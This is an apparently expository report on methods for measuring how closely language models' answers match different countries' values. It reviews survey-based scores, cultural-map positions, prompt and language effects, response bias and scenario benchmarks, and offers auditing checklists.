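People in a real country rarely all choose the same answer, and the scores are less intuitive when they disagree. In the table below, 40% of people choose option 1, 30% option 2, 20% option 3 and 10% option 4.

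| Model's answers | 1 − JS distance | 1 − JS divergence | 1 − W/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter for each option | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Always option 1 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Always option 2 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Always option 4 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

A model can get at least 0.80 on every score here by spreading its answers evenly across the options, which requires no knowledge of people's values. A score of 0.86 therefore means little unless the study also reports the score for an even spread. *WorldValuesBench* makes this comparison, and two of the four models it tested did worse than the even spread.

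The best single answer also depends on the score. Option 1, the most common answer, gets the highest Jensen-Shannon scores, while option 2, the middle of the distribution, gets the highest Wasserstein score. No single answer can get above 0.73 on the Wasserstein score, however well the model can predict the country's answers. This limit accounts for part of every gap in studies that collect one answer per prompt.

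Other studies compare averages. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a different survey, 24 questions by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede that give each country a score on six dimensions, such as individualism. The study averaged the differences between the model's scores and the country's. By this measure India was the best match of 20 countries, but only because India's scores and the models' answers for every country were all close to the global average.

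To correct for this, they divided a country's distance from the global average by the model's error for that country. If a country is 20 points from the average and the model's error is 10, the ratio is 2. A model that gave the global average for every country would score 1 on each.

### Positions on the cultural map

The Inglehart-Welzel map places each country on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and personal well-being. The vertical axis runs from traditional values to secular ones. Each country's position is based on answers to ten questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, national goals, and the qualities children should learn.

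Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, set out the calculation. A standard technique, principal component analysis, looks for the combinations of the ten answers that vary most between people. After a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, the two main combinations, PC1 and PC2, become the axes:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

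Someone with PC1 = 1 and PC2 = 0.5 is at x = 2.19 and y = 0.80. A country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' positions. A model answers the same ten questions and gets a position in the same way. A shorter straight-line distance between the model's position and a country's means a closer match.

The map makes results easy to picture, but its two axes account for only 39% of the variation in the answers, so a model can be close to a country on the map and still differ from it on several questions. A model whose answers are too religious and too tolerant of abortion for a country may even appear in the right place, because the two errors partly cancel out.

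Comparing a model with a country this way also compares a single respondent with a national average. National averages lie close together because each combines many different people, while individual answers are scattered. When Greco and colleagues had a model answer as tens of thousands of invented people, the points covered a much larger area than the countries do. A model that gives definite answers can therefore fall outside the range of real countries even if its answers would not be unusual for a person.

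### Default answers

The early studies found that models' default answers resemble those of people in rich Western countries. Durmus and colleagues tested a model made by Anthropic, where they worked, and found its answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models on the cultural map, and included GPT-4o in a version of their study published in 2024. GPT-4o's distance on the map was 0.20 from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana.

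In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the comparison with 12 models and 88 countries. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), only 0.45 from the average position of the GPT models in the earlier study. The table shows some of the other models.

| Model | Developer's base | Self-expression (x) | Secular (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
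| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |

All ten models that could be placed, including the Chinese ones, were on the self-expression side, but they were far apart. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 5.2 units apart, more than the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in the earlier study. Calling both "Western" hides most of what the map shows about them. The positions also shift with the wording of the prompt.

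The other two models are missing from the map because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1-8B never rated homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic, refused to answer about national pride. Placing a model on the map requires all ten answers, so one refusal excludes it. Excluding models that refuse could bias the results if they would have answered differently from the rest.

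Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested eight models against 66 countries and territories, using stated percentages. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored highest for the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and lowest for Myanmar (0.788) and Egypt (0.786). China was not among the countries it matched best.

For most countries, the average of all countries' answers was closer to the national answers than DeepSeek-R1's answers were. This average is a hard standard for a model's default answers, because an average is close to many countries by construction. The differences between countries are more informative. Compared with the average, DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States and closer to some other developed countries, but further from Egypt, Libya and Myanmar.

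They also tested which period's opinions the models reflect, comparing GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with waves 5, 6 and 7 on 75 questions that appear in all three. Both models matched the latest wave best. This may be because most text on the web, and most human feedback, is recent. However, the comparison covers only countries that the model matched about as well as the world average did, so it doesn't show whether the latest wave is also the best match for Egypt.

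### Answers under country prompting

Naming a country in the prompt usually brings a model's answers closer to that country's survey results. Tao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in each of the 107 countries and territories, and the average distance on the map between its answers and the survey results fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But for 29% of places, naming the country didn't help or made the match worse. The distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland, apparently because the model exaggerated what makes those countries different.

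*WorldValuesBench* described respondents in more detail, by country, education and whether they lived in a town. Given these descriptions, GPT-3.5 Turbo came within a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.2 of the human answers on 75.0% of the questions, Mixtral, a French model, on 72.2%, and Alpaca, a small model, on 11.1%. The even spread in the earlier table would also pass this threshold, with a distance of 0.17. At a stricter threshold of 0.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed on only a third of the questions.

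Wedgwood and colleagues tested more recent models and found that the way a prompt names the country strongly affects the answers. They used 13 pairings of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Hindi in India, and always wrote the prompt in the local language. The table shows how much closer the model's answers were to those of the country's people than its default answers in English were. Negative numbers mean that the answers were further away.

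| Model | Translation only | "I am from Egypt" | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | "How would someone from Egypt answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models did best when the prompt asked for a prediction. Asking for one reduced GPT-5.4's gap from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. Each prompt got only one answer, so even a model that knew the country perfectly would show part of the remaining gap. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79.0% of the prediction prompts, and most of its refusals were in Arabic. If it refused the most sensitive questions, its score reflects the easier ones.

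The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen3's answers became less like the survey answers from those last three countries. This pattern fits the earlier results for Jordan and Finland. Models seem to encode roughly how a country differs from the West, which improves their answers when the difference is large and makes them worse when it is small. The results by topic also fit this explanation. Answers about religion improved most, while answers about trust in institutions and about democracy hardly improved or got worse.

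Models made for one language predicted answers no better. Jais, an Arabic model, moved slightly away from the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 moved towards them (0.114). Jais has only 8 billion parameters, though, so this comparison can't separate the effect of training on Arabic from the effect of size.

Jian and colleagues tested whether nine open models represent 59 countries equally well, describing each respondent by country and two other traits, such as age and income. Average accuracy, meaning 1 minus the divergence, ranged from 0.538 to 0.739. GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model, scored highest. Accuracy was higher for Australia, North America and Europe than for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, it was also higher for countries with higher income per person, more internet use and better government.

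The study measured inequality as the standard deviation of the countries' scores divided by their average. This ranged from 0.029 for ChatGLM3-6B to 0.055 for Qwen2.5-72B. For GLM-4-9B it was 0.049, so a typical country's score was within about 4 percentage points of the model's average. The pattern is consistent, but the differences are smaller than the word "inequality" suggests, partly because the divergence measure compresses small gaps. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the study is better evidence of a pattern than of how current models perform.

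In one of its examples of such a gap, more than 95% of Iraqis said they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B predicted about 40% for both. On more than half of all the questions, the model's answers for Iraq were closer to Americans' real answers than to Iraqis'.

Almost every model became more accurate when the prompt included the same group's real survey answers to three related questions, and GLM-4-9B's inequality fell from 0.049 to 0.026. This method requires survey data from the group, so it can't help with countries that surveys leave out.

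Older models often did worse than a constant answer even when told which country to represent. On the corrected ratio of Sukiennik and colleagues, only five of 20 countries scored above 1. For the other 15, always giving the global average would have been more accurate than the ten models were on average. The United States had the highest ratio, 1.99, followed by Germany with 1.13, while Egypt had 0.80 and Bangladesh 0.59. The ratio favors countries with unusual values, since the same error counts for less when a country is far from the average, but that can't explain a ratio below 1.

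### Answers in another language

Studies disagree about whether translating a question into a country's language brings a model's answers closer to those of people who live there. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers were still closest to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans. For example, 57% of people in Turkey said that the government should be able to stop calls for violent protest. The model chose free speech when asked in Turkish, although it had predicted the majority view when asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer.

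Liu, Kaneko and Chu got a more positive result with newer models and the official translations of the questionnaire. They chose ten countries where the survey used only one language, so that they could compare a model's answers to a Spanish prompt, for example, with those of people who had answered in Spanish. Switching the prompt to the local language raised the score in more than 82% of 240 combinations of model, country and type of prompt. The table shows the average scores of the eight models for two countries.

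| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Country named | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Country named, with five real examples | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Translating the question helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more. But the gains were small, around 0.02 each.

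Jian and colleagues also found that prompting in the local language usually improved accuracy when the prompt named the country. They tested Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, and accuracy fell for some combinations of model and language, such as the Llama 3 models in Arabic. The most striking case was a question about whether freedom or security matters more, on which 90% of people in Jordan chose security. When asked in English to answer as a Jordanian, Qwen2.5-72B put all of its probability on freedom, but in Arabic it put 79.2% on security.

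Translation alone had little effect in the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, and it moved three of the four models slightly in the wrong direction. A difference in method could explain this. Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked for percentages, which may lead a model to estimate how speakers of the language would answer, while Wedgwood and colleagues asked for the model's own choice. Language by itself is also plausibly a weak clue to the country, because a question in Arabic could come from Morocco or Iraq.

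Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models' answers with survey answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They found that being good at a language doesn't guarantee that a model matches its speakers' values. Someone choosing a model for Denmark therefore has to test its values as well as its fluency in Danish.

### Averages that hide disagreement

A model can match a country's average answer without matching any person's answer. Suppose half of a country's people choose 1 on a five-point scale and the other half choose 5, so the average is 3. A model that always answers 3 has a mean error of zero, and if it matched the average on all ten questions of the cultural map, it would have exactly the country's position. But nobody chose 3, so its Jensen-Shannon score is 0, the lowest possible. Its Wasserstein distance is 2 out of a possible 4.

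Real models more often exaggerate the majority view, or a minority view mistaken for it. Durmus and colleagues gave a model a survey question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians had called it unacceptable and 42.1% had called it acceptable. When told to answer as a Russian, the model assigned 73.9% to unacceptable and 0.5% to acceptable. Its written explanation referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, so the model seems to have relied on a stereotype that describes a minority of Russians.

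The default answers had the same fault. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of people in Turkey and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model was closest to the Americans, but it didn't represent them well, since it gave almost no probability to an answer that two in five of them chose.

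Models also err in the other direction. GLM-4-9B, for example, presented near-unanimous trust among Iraqi families as a minority view. Both errors increase the distance score, so that score alone can't distinguish them. An auditor can tell them apart by also reporting the spread of answers, for example as the effective number of options.

Scores for separate groups capture differences that a national average removes. Jian and colleagues found an average divergence of 0.478 between the answers of different countries, 0.288 between levels of education, 0.281 between levels of income, 0.272 between age groups and 0.214 between men and women. The divergence between countries is the largest, but the others are roughly 45% to 60% as large.

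Within a country, the groups a model represents worst may also be the groups missing from its training text. *Implicit bias in digital health* compared models with survey answers about health and found that the models matched internet users and people with more education and income better than others. A model could therefore score well for Egypt by representing educated Egyptians who are online. Checking for this requires enough respondents in each group. Jian and colleagues kept every group with more than 10 people, but with 11 respondents, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. An auditor comparing rural and urban Egyptians should combine the smaller groups until each has at least a few hundred people. A national sample of 1,200 is large enough for two or three groups of that size at most.

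## Checking value scores and testing values with scenarios and debates

A model's match with Egypt on a survey means little if reversing the order of the answers would have made it match Japan instead. Researchers have found that changes this small can shift a model's answers as much as answers differ between countries.

### Changes in order, format and wording

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four ordered options and results from the same 15 countries, and put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. They then varied the format in two ways that shouldn't matter, listing the options in ascending or descending order and asking for either an option's number or its full text. The countries' answers have a standard deviation of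 0.114 on this scale, and the format changes often moved a model by more than that. A shift of that size could take a model from the middle of the 15 countries to about third place.

Ratings also shifted with the prompt in a hiring task that had no questions about values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into 600 pairs that differed in tone, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated them. Making a model explain its reasons before rating had an effect size of 0.770 for long-term orientation, but only 0.015 for power distance (acceptance of hierarchy). The ratings also changed when the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. This change is weaker evidence of instability, since people in those roles might reasonably prefer different letters.

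Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between countries. With a prompt that software had optimised using real survey answers, it was 1.94 times. By this measure, Japanese people would be a better guide to Nigerian opinion than a model answering as a Nigerian. As on the cultural map, the standard is harsh, because it compares single answers with national averages. The result is also consistent with the earlier finding that naming a country usually helps, since a model's answers can move closer to Nigerian opinion and still be further from it than Japanese opinion is.

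Leaving out a neutral option can lead a model to express a preference it otherwise would not. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a different scoring method. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, GPT-4o again favored some countries. On a five-point scale with one, it chose "No preference" for every pair. The four-point result therefore matters only for systems that have to choose.

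Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had already criticised forced choices in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They studied the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had used prompts that push a model to pick an answer. Without such prompts, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer. With them, small changes in the wording made GPT-3.5 contradict itself on 23 of the 62 statements.

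They also had GPT-3.5 write its opinion as free text. For 19 statements, it mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text, and there were no statements where the reverse happened. If the format only added noise, some answers should have changed in each direction, so the multiple-choice format probably encouraged agreement.

### Agreement regardless of content

Psychologists detect a habit of agreeing by including statements with opposite meanings. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this to 56 models, using a personality inventory with statements such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but a respondent who agrees with everything agrees with both. Two formulas separate the trait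 from the habit:

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

F is the average answer to the ordinary statements, R is the average answer to the reversed ones, and m is the midpoint of the scale. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 both to "Children should obey their parents" and to "Children should question their parents". Its trait score is 3 + (4 − 4) / 2 = 3, which is neutral, and its bias is (4 + 4) / 2 − 3 = 1. If the survey had included only the obedience statement, the model would have scored 4 and seemed fairly traditional.

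Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Among open models, it fell only slightly with size. The ten commercial models showed less bias, but still more than people when Meyer and colleagues compared them on equal terms. These figures are for personality and may not apply to questions about religion or family. But the ten questions behind the cultural map include no reversed pairs, so a study that uses only those questions can't detect response bias.

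Other researchers find more consistency. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and relatively stable psychological profiles, but cautions that they may reflect common language patterns. This doesn't answer Meyer and colleagues, because a model that always agrees would also have a perfectly stable profile. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado's more useful finding that models lean in the same political direction on many different tests. A habit of agreeing could produce this result only if agreement counted towards the same side in most of the tests.

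### Averaging over wordings

The usual reply to these studies is that researchers should ask each question in many ways and average the answers. Whether this is enough depends on how large the noise is compared with the differences between models. Nguyen and Ahmad measure this with a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

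Each term in the ratio is a standard deviation. They repeated one prompt ten times, tried 30 wordings, and compared the average answers of up to 12 models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, including six of the ten questions for GPT-4o. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the cultural map, but Qwen2.5-3B by 0.11.

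A ratio above 1 means that one answer to one prompt is unreliable, but the average of many answers can still be precise. If the variation is 0.2 between repeats, 0.6 between wordings and 0.5 between models, the ratio is (0.2 + 0.6) / 0.5 = 1.6. Averaging over 30 independent wordings divides the noise by √30, or about 5.5, which lowers the ratio to about 0.3.

However, averaging removes only errors that differ between wordings. If all 30 prompts list "agree" first, a model's tendency to choose the first option can affect every answer and stays in the average. An average also doesn't describe what a user gets from a single question, so auditors should report the spread as well. The ratio depends on which models are in the study, because adding one unusual model increases the variation between models and makes the others look more reliable.

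When the number of queries is limited, adding new wordings is usually more useful than repeating the same ones. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

### Indices that may not mean the same everywhere

A survey index combines several questions into one score. Comparing countries on that score, even before applying it to a model, assumes that the questions measure the same value in the same way everywhere. Researchers call this measurement equivalence or invariance. For example, signing petitions counts towards self-expression on the cultural map. If signing one is dangerous in a country, its people could care about self-expression as much as Swedes do and still get a lower score.

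Equivalence comes in degrees. Under metric invariance, a given increase in the underlying value changes people's answers by the same amount in every country. This is enough to compare how values relate to age or income across countries. Comparing national averages also requires scalar invariance, which means that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average in every country. The petition example fails this stricter condition.

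Didenko and colleagues summarise a dispute over a widely used index of emancipative values, which stress personal freedom, equality and having a say. Boris Sokolov found that only the index's questions on personal choice are equivalent across countries and cultural regions. Christian Welzel, who created the index, and several other researchers consider strict invariance too demanding a condition for comparing countries. Meuleman and colleagues replied that ignoring invariance distorts conclusions. Some instruments do better, such as the short set of value questions in the European Social Survey, for which research cited in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found metric invariance.

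Comparing answers one question at a time is the safest response for someone testing a model. If 70% of Egyptians agree with a statement and a model playing an Egyptian agrees 40% of the time, the 30-point gap is real whether or not the statement means the same thing in Sweden. Equivalence matters much more for a claim that the model is closer to Sweden than to Egypt on an index.

### A checklist of repeat tests

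The table lists checks that can reveal an unreliable value score.

| Change | A failed test |
|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the options | The score moves by more than the gap between the countries |
| Ask for the option's text instead of its number | The closest country changes |
| Use at least ten neutral wordings | Answers vary more between wordings than between models |
| Add a statement with the opposite meaning | The model agrees with both |
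| Add a neutral option | A clear preference disappears |
| Name several countries in turn | The answers are nearly the same for all of them |
| Ask for free text | The model argues against the option it chose |
| Leave out one topic at a time | The result depends on a single topic |

Sukiennik and colleagues saw the failure in the sixth row, with models' answers for all 20 countries bunched near the middle of almost every scale. The last row matters because values on one topic poorly predict values on another. Khan and colleagues grouped countries using only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, and the groups resembled those from all six hardly more than by chance. This was true of both people's and models' answers, so it is a limit of short tests in general.

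Ten wordings in two orders make 20 prompts per question, or 2,000 for a survey of 100 questions. The auditor can compare countries within each of the 20 versions. Suppose a model's score ranges from 0.70 to 0.80 for Egypt and from 0.72 to 0.82 for Jordan. The ranges overlap, but the ranking is still sound if Jordan scores higher in all 20 versions. If Jordan scores higher in only 11, the results don't support ranking either country above the other.

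Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the design before running the test, so that nobody can choose the most striking format afterwards.

### Scenarios with two defensible choices

Instead of survey questions, Didenko and colleagues' GYROval uses 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action. An item in this style might describe a daughter who wants to leave the family business, and the model would choose between encouraging her and reminding her of her duty. The scenarios combine seven themes, four roles for the model and eight aspects of the cultural map's two axes. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it picks the secular or emancipative option.

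They tested 20 models in English and 11 of them in Russian as well. The role made a large difference to the average score, which was 0.797 when models judged someone else's behaviour and 0.573 when they acted as an agent. Some models were much more sensitive to the role than others. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek v3.2's score varied by 0.071 between roles, while the score of GigaChat 2 Max, a Russian model, varied by 0.461. A model's score as an adviser may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do as an agent.

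The models' order was more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and would average 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. Across the four roles, it was 0.74 for the emancipative axis and 0.51 for the secular one. The ranking was stable mainly at the top and bottom. T-Lite, another Russian model, ranked 19th in one role and 4th in another.

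Switching to Russian changed scores by only about 0.03 on average. The models with the largest changes came from both Russian and Chinese developers.

A flaw in the order of the answer options could affect all of these results. Didenko and colleagues could tell from the wording which option was secular or emancipative in 141 items, and in 129 of them it was the second option. A model that always picked the second option would score 0.91 on those items whatever its values. It would also keep its rank in every role and language, so stable rankings can't rule out an order effect. A pilot test found no substantial effect, but they have no record of its size. Swapping the options in half of the prompts would show whether order affects the scores.

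GYROval also has no human answers, so it can show that one model chooses freedom over duty more often than another, but not which model is closer to what Egyptians would choose.

### Statements from real debates

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) used 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Four models labelled how agreement with each statement relates to Hofstede's dimensions, on a scale from −2 to 2. The same models then generated arguments for and against each statement in English and Chinese and indicated whether they agreed with it.

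Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed. In their main comparison, American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people. But that comparison includes only statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. If the groups gave the same answer to 270 statements and different answers to 11, the comparison would use only those 11 and show a large cultural gap, even though the models agreed on 96% of the statements.

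The average scores for all relevant statements look different. The American models in the table answered in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 (US) | Llama 3 (US) | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Qwen 2.5 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of hierarchy | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Drive for achievement | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
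| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

On five of the six dimensions, Llama 3 is closer to DeepSeek-R1 than to GPT-4.1. The comparison also covers only two models per country, so it is poor support for a national pattern.

The labels and translations add further doubt. People who checked a sample of the judgements about which dimension a statement belongs to confirmed about 95% of them, but they disagreed with each other about the scores. Google Translate produced the Chinese text, and no Chinese speaker checked it.

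Survey-based tests also give little sign of a home advantage. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had an American, a Polish and a Chinese model answer survey questions as 63 demographic groups from the three countries. None matched its home country best, and the largest mismatch in the study was between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and people in China. Qwen3-4B is small, so the result may not hold for larger Chinese models, but DeepSeek-R1 also matched the United States better than China in the survey comparison by Liu, Kaneko and Chu.

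### Political neutrality in 16 languages

People often ask a model to write about a political subject without asking for its opinion. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) measured which way such writing leans, using 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, about 74,000 in all. They trained a program to distinguish the passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral ones on a scale between them. If the neutral passages about climate policy average 0.3 in one language and −0.1 in another, the model leans further towards the policy in the first language.

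Language and its interactions accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in these neutral points, topic for 26%, and everything to do with the model for 12%. No language shifted the neutral point in the same direction on every topic, so developers can't correct for a language's effect with a fixed adjustment. The pattern was similar in all 11 models.

But the systematic part is only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% is between passages for the same model, language and topic, and comes mainly from the wording of the request. When Amayuelas and colleagues compared random halves of the data, averages over ten prompts still had a reliability of 0.93, which is good evidence for averaging even when single answers are very noisy.

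Amayuelas and colleagues found no link beyond chance between the language pattern and cultural values, so the results don't show that models adopt the values of a language's speakers. All the models received the same translated phrases, so a slightly loaded translation could look like an effect of the language. Human raters agreed only modestly with the program on single passages (correlations of 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between raters), but agreed more closely on averages for whole topics (0.51 to 0.77).

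Language mattered far more here than in GYROval, perhaps because writing a passage leaves more room for variation than choosing between two actions. The scale may hide some differences between models because it runs between each model's own arguments, so a slant that appears in all three kinds of passage cancels out.

### Situations chosen by community members

Realistic tests usually lack human answers to the same questions. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected such answers for the Re³Culture dataset. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 for each country. They screened participants on nationality, residence, language, family background and the culture they identify with, and sought a spread of ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups.

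Participants chose which questions to answer from a set that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had filtered from chat logs and earlier datasets to include only those that depend on a value judgement. They answered a question only if they rated it at least 4 for importance in their culture, for distinctiveness and for likelihood in real life. For each one, they stated which values should take priority and gave a response that fit those values. The dataset has responses to more than 6,000 such questions, along with over 1,400 completed value questionnaires.

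Yao and colleagues compared what people say in a questionnaire with what they prioritise in a specific situation. Questionnaire answers only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. For example, someone might put tradition first at a funeral but personal freedom first when choosing a career. People also reached similar answers for different reasons, so a model's advice may match a Korean respondent's without reflecting the same values.

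Naming the culture in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to the participants', but the models' answers varied less than people's and resembled some subgroups more than others. Naming a country in the prompt had similar effects on survey answers, so these effects don't come only from the survey format.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the sample isn't nationally representative. Asking for culturally distinctive situations probably also exaggerates the differences between the four cultures, so a model's average error on these questions is likely to be larger than its error on everyday requests.

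### Contested topics, social norms and everyday knowledge

Three other well-known benchmarks appear in discussions of cultural values, but only one is mainly about values.

CIVICS, by Pistilli and colleagues (2024), contains statements in five languages on contested subjects such as immigration, disability rights and surrogacy. Models differed in how far they agreed with the statements and how often they refused to respond. Yao and colleagues took questions from CIVICS and classed it among datasets without human responses. Like GYROval, it can show how models differ but not which of them represents a population.

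NormAd describes social situations based on etiquette from 75 countries and asks whether a person's behaviour is acceptable. For example, an item might describe a guest in Cairo who accepts a second helping the first time the host offers it. The model answers yes, no or neutral, and its score is the share of correct answers. Models do much better when the prompt states the relevant rule than when it names only the country, so a large part of the difficulty is knowing the rule.

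In the answer key, each norm applies to a whole country. A model that always labels the guest rude gets full marks, even if 30% of Egyptians wouldn't mind the guest's behavior.

BLEnD measures everyday knowledge. Native speakers in 16 countries supplied its questions and answers in 13 languages, with five annotators per question. A question might be about what people usually eat at a wedding. Two Egyptians should give the same answer even if one loves wedding food and the other dislikes it, because the question is about what people do, not what they think is right. Yao and colleagues also class BLEnD as a test of cultural knowledge.

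### Recognition by the people described

Another way to check survey-based values is to turn them into ordinary answers and ask people whether they recognise them. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started with Integrated Values Surveys responses from 100 people in each of 20 countries, keeping only questions about what people ought to do. Language models turned each person's responses into everyday dilemmas, each with one answer that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues used the resulting set of about 500,000 examples to train separate versions of a small Llama model for five countries.

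In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of answers, one from a survey-trained model and one from a comparison model, and chose the answer "more typical of values commonly held in" their country. They chose the survey-trained models' answers more often.

The result is encouraging because information could have been lost when the program wrote the dilemmas or when the model learned from them. It suggests that survey answers contain something people recognise in realistic advice. But the test favoured the method, because the evaluators saw only dilemmas from the 36 on which an automatic score had found the largest differences between the models. They might have seen little difference on ordinary requests.

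The question also asked evaluators what is typical of the country, not what they believed. This avoids treating a few dozen online workers as a national sample, but evaluators may also judge a stereotype to be typical. A model that exaggerated the majority view could therefore do well in this test while poorly matching the spread of survey answers.

### Realism against a human baseline

The more a test resembles ordinary use, the less human data there usually is to compare it with.

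| Test | The model's task | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Choose a survey answer | National samples, same questions |
| Debate statements | Agree or disagree, with arguments | National scores from other questions |
| GYROval | Choose between two actions | None |
| Neutrality in 16 languages | Write a passage | A few raters, to check the scoring |
| Re³Culture | Respond to a situation | At least 150 people per culture, same questions |
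| PLURAL's blind test | Respond to a dilemma | Judgements of which answer is typical |

Survey results aren't a reliable substitute for the more realistic tests. Didenko and colleagues cite *STONIC*, a 2026 study that compared the values models expressed in a questionnaire with those in their free-text responses to situations. The median correlation was 0.04, so the questionnaire barely predicted the values in the responses. Models' unstable questionnaire answers may explain part of this gap. The difference between abstract and concrete questions probably explains some of it too, since questionnaires also predicted people's priorities poorly in Re³Culture.

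Realistic tests have their own measurement problems. Researchers have to classify the values expressed in free-text answers, often with another language model that has its own biases. Asking the tested model to choose between two actions avoids this problem, but the order of the options then affects the answer again.

The survey is still the best place to start for a claim about how well a model represents Egyptians, because 1,200 of them answered it. The auditor can then write scenarios on the topics where the model did best and worst, and have both the model and Egyptians respond to them. With 150 respondents, a result of 50% has a margin of error of 8 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank similar models, but precise enough to detect a model that always gives the same advice on a question that divides Egyptians evenly.

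## Connecting what is in the corpus to how the model behaves

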